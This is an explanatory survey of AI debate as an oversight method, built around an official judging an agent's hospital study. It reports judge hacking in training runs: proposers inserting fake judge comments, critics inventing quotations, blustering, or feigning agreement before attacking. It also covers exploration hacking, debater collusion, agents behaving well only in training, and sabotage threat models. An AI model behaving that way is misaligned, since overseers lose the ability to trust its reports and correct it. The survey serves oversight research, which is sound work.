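In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each debater's best policy whatever the other does. If Alice's answer is true and she has a stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer, she always wins by presenting it honestly. If her answer is false, Bob catches her with at least the calculated probability by following the sampling rule, however cleverly she builds her argument.

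The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is weaker because Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's. He needs to know how she plays to choose his probabilities, and he may have to change his strategy if she changes hers. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to train. Their guarantee also applies to each question separately, so it covers the official's one study, provided her judgments are correct and she can carry out enough runs.

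However, the protocol uses very little of Bob's expertise. He has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, calculate the weights and choose at random. A simple program could do much of this for a rule such as majority vote. The result resembles an audit of Alice's evidence more than an argument between two experts. If Bob knows which paper is wrong, he should go straight to it, but the guarantee doesn't depend on his knowing.

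### How much better could the rules be?

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound, a minimum number of human judgments that any rules require. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and there are *d* levels, a method needs on the order of ρᵈ judgments. For three levels with ρ at 4, a method that is right 99% of the time on both true and false conclusions needs roughly 60. Better rules could therefore cut the 293 runs to about a fifth, but not much further.

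A fragile conclusion can fail in many ways. If a checker can ask only a few questions, at least one small set of errors that could overturn the conclusion falls almost entirely on questions it rarely asks. A dishonest debater who makes those errors will usually give the checker the same answers as an honest one. Seeing the entire argument doesn't help, because the checker still doesn't know whether the end claims are true.

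The bound assumes that the only way to learn what a person would decide about an end claim is to ask them, and that the end claims are all different questions. In practice, Bob may predict many human answers or notice that two papers share an error. To improve on the bound, researchers would need to add such knowledge to the model. They can't directly use the strongest classical methods, which inspect the program that performs the judgment, because nobody has such a program for human judgment.

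Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether a second debater is necessary. They object that debate requires two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. They return to interactive proofs, an older method in which a checker questions a single untrusted prover. Interactive proofs can verify enormous computations when every step is mathematically defined, but the classical results no longer hold when some steps require querying a black box, such as a person, which is why researchers turned to competing debaters.

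Chen and colleagues recover the single-prover method for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the black box's answers change. If up to 5% of the human answers could be wrong without affecting the result, a checker needs on the order of 20 spot checks, however many answers the computation used. This figure is for a version that is secure only against a prover with limited computing power. Later questions can depend on earlier answers, so a cheating prover might change the earlier ones to suit the check. In one version, the prover must first send checksums, short summaries that make its answers hard to change later.

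Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover method can handle every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker may have to verify all of them. A single prover therefore faces much the same obstacle as two debaters, which suggests that the obstacle comes more from fragile arguments than from the rules of debate.

Chen and colleagues need someone to specify the whole computation at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice split claims as the debate proceeds. For the hospital study, an agent could specify its statistical calculations in advance, but probably not all the considerations behind its judgment about the eleventh hospital.

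### Do real proposals have such robust support?

A mathematical proof usually fails if even one step is wrong, however many others are sound. The sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts was serious even if every other line was correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check the mathematical sub-claims and reserving debate for evidence that depends on human judgment. This would help with the study's formulas, but someone would still have to decide whether the formulas suited the data.

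Empirical research looks more promising because a conclusion can rest on many studies, hospitals or measurements, although a single step can still affect all of them. For example, the home-visit finding may seem robust because it holds in nine of the eleven hospitals, but the opponent could show that the agent merged all their records with the same faulty line of code. The hospitals then can't be treated as eleven separate pieces of evidence, because all their results depend on that line.

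The number of runs stays manageable when a conclusion depends on only a few necessary steps. Suppose the study depends on 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and 66 out of 99 independent checks support each one. If the conclusion is false, a step picked at random has at least a 1 in 20 chance of being false, and a random pick from that false step's checks has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. The combined chance is at least 1 in 80, so about 370 runs would detect a false conclusion 99% of the time. In a long chain, where claims split in two ten times and every one has to be true, ρ is only 2 at each level, but the chance of finding an error falls to 1 in 1,024.

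Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgments more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes, but an argument that needs a false step still depends on that step. Everyone who judges the step correctly will report that it is false, and a random check still has to reach it before anyone can judge it.

The rule for combining evidence is another weak point. In the example with 99 papers, the proof guarantees a reliable answer to whether most of them are correct and support the assumption. Even if most do, the assumption could still be false, because researchers may have published only their favourable results. The debaters have to agree on the rule before the debate begins, and the official has to be satisfied that it gives good reason to believe the conclusion.

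Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust fragile arguments that rest on uncertain human judgments. For a more robust argument, the official could ask the agent for three analyses that use different data and different code, and accept its conclusion only if at least two support it. If the agent claims that all three support a false conclusion, at least two of those claims are wrong, so checking one at random has at least a two-in-three chance of finding an error.

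### Can models learn to win these debates?

A winning strategy is useful only if a model can learn it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory mostly analyses debaters who already know how the judge decides. They also doubt that future AI systems' advantage over people will come mainly from faster computation, and think it more likely that these systems will have learned facts about the world that people haven't.

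In Lechner and colleagues' model, questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer suggests an answer, a Responder argues against it, and both see the judge's verdict. Neither debater knows in advance which arguments will persuade her. The researchers count how many wrong answers the Proposer gives in the long run, but the debaters never see that count because nobody tells them the correct answers.

One example shows how an apparently reasonable objective can fail. The Proposer can choose between two arguments. One always leads the judge to the right verdict, and the other leads her to believe whatever the Responder says. If the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, and the Responder merely agrees, the Proposer keeps winning and never learns. This happens a quarter of the time. Agreeing is still optimal for a Responder that tries to minimise its worst-case losses, because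 in the worst case it loses every round whatever it says.

Lechner and colleagues propose minimising regret instead, which excludes the rounds that the Responder couldn't have won. The Responder then contradicts the Proposer every time, and the expected total number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however long the process continues. A Responder trained in the usual way to win verdicts would probably also learn to stop agreeing, so the example is a stronger objection to one mathematical objective than to debate in practice.

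They also construct a case where opposing debaters can give wrong answers half the time even with the better objective, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The debaters can work out in advance the correct answer to every question but one, and cooperating debaters can give the answers they know. But the argument that is sure to win over the judge differs from question to question, and a Proposer trying to win verdicts has to guess it, even when it knows the correct answer.

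The researchers conclude that cooperation deserves more attention as a training method. But their cooperating debaters already share the goal of giving correct answers, and debate is meant to train models that may not. A trainer can't directly reward debaters for making fewer mistakes, because the verdicts don't show how many they made. Giving them a shared reward based on verdicts brings back the risk that they agree on a set of lies.

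Lechner and colleagues' results on mistaken verdicts are more worrying, even for debaters who cooperate. When a model learns from labelled answers and some labels are wrong, known methods can bring its error rate close to the share of wrong labels. In debate, each wrong verdict can cause several wrong answers. They construct problems that cooperating debaters could learn with *d* mistakes if the judge never erred, but where *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. They also give a learning method that keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16 × *k* × *d*. These are worst-case problems, and the paper includes no experiments measuring how much a few wrong verdicts would harm language models that learn from debates about real studies.

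## Training models to win debates

Lechner and colleagues argue that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. The 2018 paper also proposed debate mainly as a training method, but most later experiments told an ordinary model to debate without having rewarded it for winning. Such a model was unlikely to have learned the judge's weak points, so we can learn little from its debates about how a model would argue after thousands of rewarded wins.

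The official may depend on such training without staging a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) proposes using only the trained model's first answer, as the 2018 paper suggested, and her 140-page study could be such an answer. If she does stage a debate, trained debaters will have had far more practice at winning than the models in the prompted experiments.

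### Self-play and reward hacking

In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself and the judge picks a winner. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the winning arguments and less likely to produce the losing ones. Both sides improve together, so the model always faces an opponent of about its own strength.

Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task any better. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model trained on a number puzzle using ratings from a fixed scoring program. During training, the ratings rose from about 3 to over 80, while the share of correct answers fell from 78% to zero. Starting with a better scorer didn't prevent this, but updating the scorer on the model's new answers did.

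Researchers who rely on a judge's scores can be misled too. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) compared a new way of running seven models with the old way. Six of the models had been trained on rewards from a model judge. For every model, one judge preferred the new way and a judge from a different model family preferred the old way.

### Training on stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 on the hidden-text story questions. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. The winning argument received a reward equal to the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the losing argument received a penalty of the same size. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge by showing it the correct answers to some of the questions.

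Over fifty training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that had the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Each figure averages over weak and strong debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge. Radhakrishnan found no clear sign that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. The method also needs questions with known answers. For new subjects, Radhakrishnan planned to train the judge where answers exist and then leave it unchanged, but didn't report a test of this in the update.

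Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to find that training the debaters helped. They used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on the same kind of questions. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, because the original sided with a single adviser 72% of the time. They left this judge unchanged while the debaters trained:

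1. When its turn comes, the debater writes two speeches instead of one.
2. The debate continues separately from each speech.
3. At the end of each branch, the judge states its confidence in the debater's answer.
4. Training favours the speech that led to higher confidence.

The usual form of this method, direct preference optimization, records only which of two texts is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches lead to average confidences *r*₁ and *r*₂, they trained the model toward a preference of 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))) for the first speech. Confidences of 70% and 60% give a preference of 67%, while 80% and 40% give 94%. Small differences, which may be noise, therefore have little influence.

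Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to win debates. The trained model beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with trained debaters than with untrained ones. The researchers also trained a single adviser to win the judge's approval. The judge's approval rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge didn't become more accurate.

They then compared four ways of presenting arguments to the judge, averaged over all stages of training:

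| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point difference between the first and last rows came from letting the judge hear a case for each answer, with no replies. The judge was also as accurate after one-round debates, which allowed no replies, as after two-round debates. So these debaters helped the judge mainly by presenting evidence for both answers, with little sign that they helped by exposing each other's mistakes.

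After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story. The adviser quoted less, though that estimate is uncertain, and its second speech mostly repeated quotations from its first. When Arnesen and colleagues brought in a different judge, the debaters that had won most often still did (a correlation of 0.98), but the advisers' success carried over much less well (0.51). The adviser had apparently learned tricks specific to the original judge. This is good evidence that having an opponent discourages judge hacking, at least where the debaters can quote a text that the judge cannot see.

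### Against a judge that never changes

In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind tested debate training on a visible task, competition mathematics, with much stronger models (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, summarised in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post). A program can check the final answers to these problems. The experimenters used the correct answers to measure progress but hid them from the debaters and the judge.

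One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout. It could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The debating model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. Each round of training worked like this:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes out a solution.
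2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

For comparison, the team also trained a proposer on the judge's votes without a critic, and another directly on the correct answers.

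| What the proposer learned from | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on the correct answers shows roughly what the model could have learned. Without debate, the judge's training fell 4.67 points short of that. Debate gained 2.11 points, recovering about 45% of the gap. The percentage is uncertain because both differences are small and the figure for correct answers comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the same gain would have recovered 37%. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

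After the peak, accuracy without a critic fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak. A developer who has the correct answers can stop training when accuracy peaks, but one training an agent on hospital studies doesn't have them. She sees only the reward, so she can't tell that the agent is getting worse.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

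MCC = (right answers accepted × wrong answers rejected − wrong answers accepted × right answers rejected) / √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

An invented example with 100 answers, 70 of them right, shows how the reward can rise as the judge gets worse:

| Invented example | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
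| After judge hacking | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

The lone proposer learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone or called the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't develop most of these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called the problem flawed.

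Such tricks are easier to learn than mathematics because they work on almost every problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the models were much less able to apply what they had learned from the correct answers to new problems, but their ability to please the judge declined far less. An agent could therefore pick up a habit from a few exploitable cases and use it in all its work.

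The team also prompted the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one merely prompted to.

### When the critic hacks the judge

Debate protected the judge from the proposer only because the team also limited the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. The team then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised any excess. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

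The 150-word limit stops bluster, but it also stops some good objections, because some errors take longer to explain. In 150 words, a critic of the hospital study could point to the twelve lines that discard early deaths. It would struggle to explain why the agent's reason for dropping the eleventh hospital also applies to two hospitals the agent kept, and why that changes the result.

Even with the limit, the critics were not honest. Some objections identified steps the proposer had skipped, but others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it was rewarded only when the proposer lost. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also describe critics using bold and capital letters to demand a verdict against a supposedly catastrophic flaw.

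They partly accept this, comparing the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They let the critic lie as long as the proposer learns to write solutions that survive its attacks. That is reasonable for a developer who will discard the critiques, but much less reassuring for the official if she means to read them, since Liu and colleagues found that style can sway people too.

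In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. The critic could identify wrong solutions well before it could convince the judge that they were wrong, which is a problem for any method that relies on experts to explain errors to non-experts.

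Letting the proposer reply helped when the judge was weaker but made no difference with the normal judge. The team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the proposer could reply, the judge's verdicts were more reliable, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. However, the replies were not good examples of argument either, as they used capital letters and made accusations of their own.

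All these judges were models similar to the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* shows that people and models can respond differently to the same debates, so debaters trained against a human judge may learn different tricks.

### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic on harder problems from MATH, an older collection of competition questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer became more accurate, ending up between a proposer trained on the judge alone and one trained on the correct answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

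The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to say in its first speech that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, was also increasingly persuaded by the critic, but more slowly.

The proposer could still improve because training compared several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Nearly every attempt loses, but a correct one is five times as likely to win, so training favours correct solutions. A developer who wants a better proposer could tolerate this, but an official who judged a single study this way would probably reject it whether it was sound or flawed.

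Several differences could explain why the DeepMind judge held up better. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems before training. A critic that must always attack then mostly faces correct solutions, so bluster is often its only way to win. The DeepMind problems left more real errors to expose. Wells and colleagues also let each speech run to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, whereas DeepMind limited speeches to 150 words or fewer. Speaking order is a less likely explanation, because the critic had the last word in both versions of the Wells experiment and in DeepMind's main experiment.

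The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Both teams found that training improved the proposer and that a critic with enough freedom learns to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues treat their numbers as illustrative because they ran each condition only once and put more work into the debate prompts than into the comparison prompts. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether the critic would find a way around these fixes.

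### Whether the critic needs training at all

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, poses a more basic challenge. The researchers simulated training by selecting from many model outputs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500, and a weaker judge scored the results. The researchers could then strengthen the proposer by picking the solution the judge scored highest, and separately strengthen the critic by picking the critiques that lowered solutions' scores the most.

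One study used 28 questions in programming, coloured-grid puzzles and Lean proofs. On the programming questions, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, a clear case of judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Picking the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference on any of the three tasks. Replies to the critiques improved accuracy on the programs and puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs.

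One of Gould and colleagues' programming examples shows how selecting critiques can affect the judge. Part of the problem is to find the average number of steps a walker takes to visit three points in a row, starting at the middle one and moving at random. The answer is 5, with one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The proposer's formula gave 6. A weak critique also calculated 6, called the match accidental, and left the judge 59% confident in the proposer. A stronger critique claimed the correct answer was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. Gould and colleagues present this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail on this case, but the critique's figure is also wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict by accepting a false calculation.

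Debate was originally meant to make each side better at exposing the other through training, so it loses much of its rationale if critics don't need training. The DeepMind team found some evidence that they do. In their preliminary runs, critics that stayed fixed while the proposer trained did no better than having no critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests one reason training could matter. Its untrained critics helped only if they could assess answers better than the judge, and a critic can overtake a fixed judge through training.

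The simulation could also have missed the benefit of training. Selection only picks from responses Claude would already write, so it would rarely turn up a trick such as impersonating the judge. It also treats each question separately, while a model in training can learn one trick and use it everywhere. An opponent that keeps learning may be most useful against such tricks. Gould and colleagues call their results on this point inconclusive and suggest repeating the test on harder questions or with a more strongly optimised proposer.

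A follow-up comment on their post suggests a method that takes fewer resources. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, while selecting the most damaging critique usually added little. For the hospital study, the authority could collect a dozen independent critiques, have a model judge score the study after each, and look at the average instead of the most alarming result.

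### Rewarding critics for real flaws

Rewarding a critic only for winning does not discourage false objections. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, faced the same problem on a much larger scale when they trained a model to write mathematical proofs. They first trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for matching human experts' scores. But the verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and listing flaws that did not exist. So they trained a second checker to rate whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. By the second checker's ratings, the quality of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

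Shao and colleagues then trained a proof writer on the verifier's scores, and also rewarded it for reporting its own errors. As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder training examples. To produce them, the team ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the second checker to confirm any flaws it reported. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human marking entirely. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the experts who graded its proofs, though it used a great deal of computation on each problem.

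This is not debate, because the verifier gains nothing when the proof writer fails. *RLAC* (2025) is closer. Its critic names a requirement that an answer probably violates, an outside validator checks whether it does, and both the critic and the writer learn from the result. Both systems include a check on whether the objection is true, which the DeepMind critic lacked.

For that check, Shao and colleagues started with mathematicians who scored proofs and then criticisms of proofs. The health authority could use a program to test an objection about a calculation, but for an objection about the dropped hospital, it would first need statisticians to grade many similar objections. The statisticians would also have to grade them correctly, and the official wanted a debate because she could not make that kind of judgment herself.

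## From a debate verdict to an approved action

Suppose the debate over the hospital study goes well. The defence shows why the eleventh hospital's records were unusable, the opponent finds no other serious fault, and the official correctly concludes that no error in the study is big enough to overturn its finding. She still has to decide whether to pay for home visits across the region, and perhaps whether to let the agent run them. The verdict on the study doesn't settle what the programme is worth or how the agent will behave on work that nobody debates. She also needs to know how often approvals like hers turn out to be mistakes.

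That figure depends as much on the quality of the agent's proposals as on the accuracy of her judgment. In the earlier invented example of a thousand studies, debate was 80% accurate and led to the approval of 720 sound studies and 20 flawed ones, so 2.7% of approvals were mistakes. If half the studies had been flawed, an equally accurate judge would have approved 400 sound ones and 100 flawed ones, and 20% of her approvals would have been mistakes.

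Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on an agent trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their setting, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own research. One copy advises staff and cannot run code. Another works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results. Their argument has four claims:

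1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low once people are using it.
4. The setting can absorb the errors that remain.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They published it mainly to show which pieces are missing.

### Does the agent play as well as it can?

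The formal guarantees for debate apply to players who could not do better by changing strategy. A developer can see when training stops improving the players, but a large change in strategy might still help them even if small changes don't.

Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of this in their mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind. They matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Proposers from later in training did better until about 40% of the way through the run, and later critics did better until about 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and the players didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies. This is reasonable evidence that training had settled. But the opponents were only 5% of the run apart, so the test would not reveal a winning strategy that neither side had tried.

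A model that understood its own training might deliberately avoid certain strategies. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model tries, so avoiding a strategy would keep it from being rewarded. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Suppose a critic could expose a certain kind of flaw but mentions it only once in a million debates. Over 100,000 training debates, there is about a one in ten chance that it mentions the flaw at all. The developer would see that the critic had stopped improving and might conclude that it had nothing more to learn. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models built to hold back in this way can resist training, although monitoring could detect the simple forms tested.

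Buhl and colleagues therefore want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the agent isn't passing up large rewards. They don't yet know how to get one. One idea is to draw many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward it could gain by trying more options. Another is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward barely falls, they would take that as evidence that the proposer had not been holding back. This test would be less convincing if the critic was also holding back.

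### Could the debaters cooperate?

A critic that doesn't report a flaw it has noticed loses reward, so training should favour reporting. But if critics almost never report such flaws during training, there are too few examples to reward, and the behaviour could persist. Both sides often use the same model weights, as in the DeepMind experiment, so they could both withhold flaws without agreeing to do so.

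In the closest test so far, the DeepMind team prompted both players to mislead a weakened judge. At first, the proposer sometimes wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then overrode the proposer's instruction, as it had when only the proposer was prompted this way, and the proposer became about as accurate as usual. The critic kept inventing errors, which made the judge's verdicts worse. The proposer's recovery is encouraging, but the two players still had opposing rewards, so the result is weak evidence about models that share a goal of their own.

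Buhl and colleagues also worry about other ways models could collude. A model that stands in for human judges during training could help the agent by misreporting what people would decide. The copy that advises staff could coordinate with the copy that does the research. Separate runs might even coordinate without communicating, because they come from the same model, and resetting the data centre would not prevent this.

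Debate can also include cooperation. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models worked together to find where they disagreed, examine the evidence, and either reach consensus or identify the point they still disagreed on. Non-expert model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The gain suggests that arguing to win can make a disagreement harder to explain. However, if both models have an incentive to leave an error alone, the method gives neither a reason to expose it. For the hospital study, the authority could use the method to narrow the dispute, then reward an opponent for attacking whatever the two models agreed on.

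### Does winning require the truth?

To connect winning with correctness, Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate, in which the debaters write out every possible argument and counterargument and a judge assesses every path through them. No one could run such a debate in practice. The developer would have to show that the real debate gives nearly the same answers as the exhaustive one, and that the exhaustive one is nearly always right.

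Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first part. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to deal with them, at least when the argument is stable. If the rules produce no answer when an argument is too fragile, the agent becomes less useful but not less safe.

Even the exhaustive debate could reject a true conclusion because it rests on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument, or accept a false one because every step looks sound. For example, the defence could again shift between two meanings of "unreliable", and a judge who sees only one sub-claim at a time would miss it. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include the cross-examination that could expose the shift, and Buhl and colleagues hope later rules will combine the two.

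The judges also have to be free of large systematic errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an average improvement, which is helpful evidence, but people can improve on average while most of them are still wrong on one type of question. In Liu and colleagues' debates about detective stories, people named the real culprit 72% of the time in one story and only 29% in another. Training on verdicts like those in the second story would reward the debater who lied. The researchers had picked suspects whom readers tended to blame, so the low figure may be unusual, but training an agent to win rewards it for finding such cases.

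Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. This might protect an honest debater from a judge's prejudice about messy hospital records. But a dishonest debater could block the question that would expose it, so someone would have to decide which blocks to allow.

Model judges also need testing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends checking the critic and judge in advance. Passing that check would be evidence that debate improves verdicts on similar tasks, but it would not establish a limit on the agent's error rate after training.

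### Does honesty last?

An agent can change its behaviour when its work changes, or behave well only while it believes it is in training. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training it during use. Debates would cover every answer and every action in the data centre, and the developer would regularly retrain the agent on the results. The agent would then face the same incentives during use as it did in training.

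No debate experiment has tested whether an agent stays honest over a real deployment. The DeepMind proposer stayed near its peak accuracy as training continued, but the team measured this on new problems of the same kind. The official would also depend on the developer to keep running debates on work like hers and to find competent judges for them. If the developer trained the agent on mathematics and then sold it to hospitals, the mathematics results would be weak evidence of how long it would stay honest there.

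The sketch adds a stricter check for the final research paper. The developer trains a copy of the agent to assess the paper, runs several debates, and uses the paper only if it passes every one. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are five debates and each misses a flaw 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all five miss it only 0.03% of the time. But if they tend to miss the same flaws, the fifth debate may be no more likely to find the flaw than the first. The rule also rejects more sound papers than a single debate would. If each debate independently accepts a sound paper 90% of the time, only 59% of sound papers pass all five.

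### How many errors can the decision bear?

Buhl and colleagues designed their argument for low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage before the next round of retraining. The health authority can similarly distinguish reversible decisions from irreversible ones.

Suppose 2% of the agent's approved proposals are wrong. Over a year, the agent proposes 500 changes to the home-visit rota, and staff can undo a bad change within a week. It also proposes selling a small hospital, because home visits should make the beds unnecessary. If that proposal is wrong, the authority will have to build a replacement.

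| Invented example | 500 rota changes | One hospital sale |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the proposal is right | £500 each | £5 million |
| Loss if it is wrong | £2,000 each | £400 million |
| Expected gain from right approvals | £245,000 | £4.9 million |
| Expected loss from wrong approvals | £20,000 | £8 million |
| Error rate at which approval stops paying | 20% | 1.2% |

The last row is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The same 2% error rate is well below the limit for the rota but above it for the hospital. Staff will also notice some of the ten or so bad rota changes and can correct the agent or stop using it, but after the sale it is too late for a correction.

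The authority also needs evidence that the error rate is below the limit. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 20%, it would need 14 comparable approvals in a row that turned out right. For a limit of 1.2%, it would need about 240, and no authority has records of that many comparable hospital sales. It could instead make the decision easier to reverse, for example by leasing out the building for two years before selling it.

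Buhl and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that the agent uses each error to do as much harm as possible. They then ask how many harmful actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome. With 500 decisions and a 2% error rate, there are ten errors on average. If it takes thirty errors to cause serious harm, and errors are independent, the chance of reaching thirty is less than one in a million. If one error is enough, the chance of serious harm is above 99.99%.

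Assuming that errors are independent is generous when the agent might be scheming. An agent could average a 2% error rate by getting everything wrong in one year out of fifty. Resetting the data centre and frequently retraining the agent are meant to stop errors from building up like this. For decisions where a single error could be disastrous, Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas, such as having the agent propose many actions and debating them before it carries one out.

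### What a correct verdict leaves open

The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments, but the official can't avoid them. Suppose the programme costs £4 million a year and prevents 800 admissions, which is £5,000 per admission avoided. She could spend the same money on faster ambulances. Two honest debaters could agree on every figure and still disagree about which use of the money is better, because they place different weights on a frail patient's independence and an accident victim's survival.

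Choices between patients' interests have no agreed correct answers, so nobody can measure whether debate improves them. Kenton and colleagues expect a model judge to have much more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones on subjective questions than in mathematics. A debate could still help by showing which disagreements are about facts. Someone with the authority to decide must then make the choice and be accountable for it.

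Forecasts are different because some of them can eventually be checked. The authority will learn how many patients go to hospital next year, but not how many would have gone if it had made the opposite decision about funding the programme. The official can ask both debaters for predictions that she can check sooner, such as admissions over three months in a district that starts home visits early, compared with a similar district that waits. This would test only part of the forecast, but neither side could win that part by arguing well.

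Debaters who make only true statements can still choose which truths to present and how. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show in a mathematical model that this choice can affect what the judge learns beyond the verdict, even when the verdict is right.

### One person questioning one model

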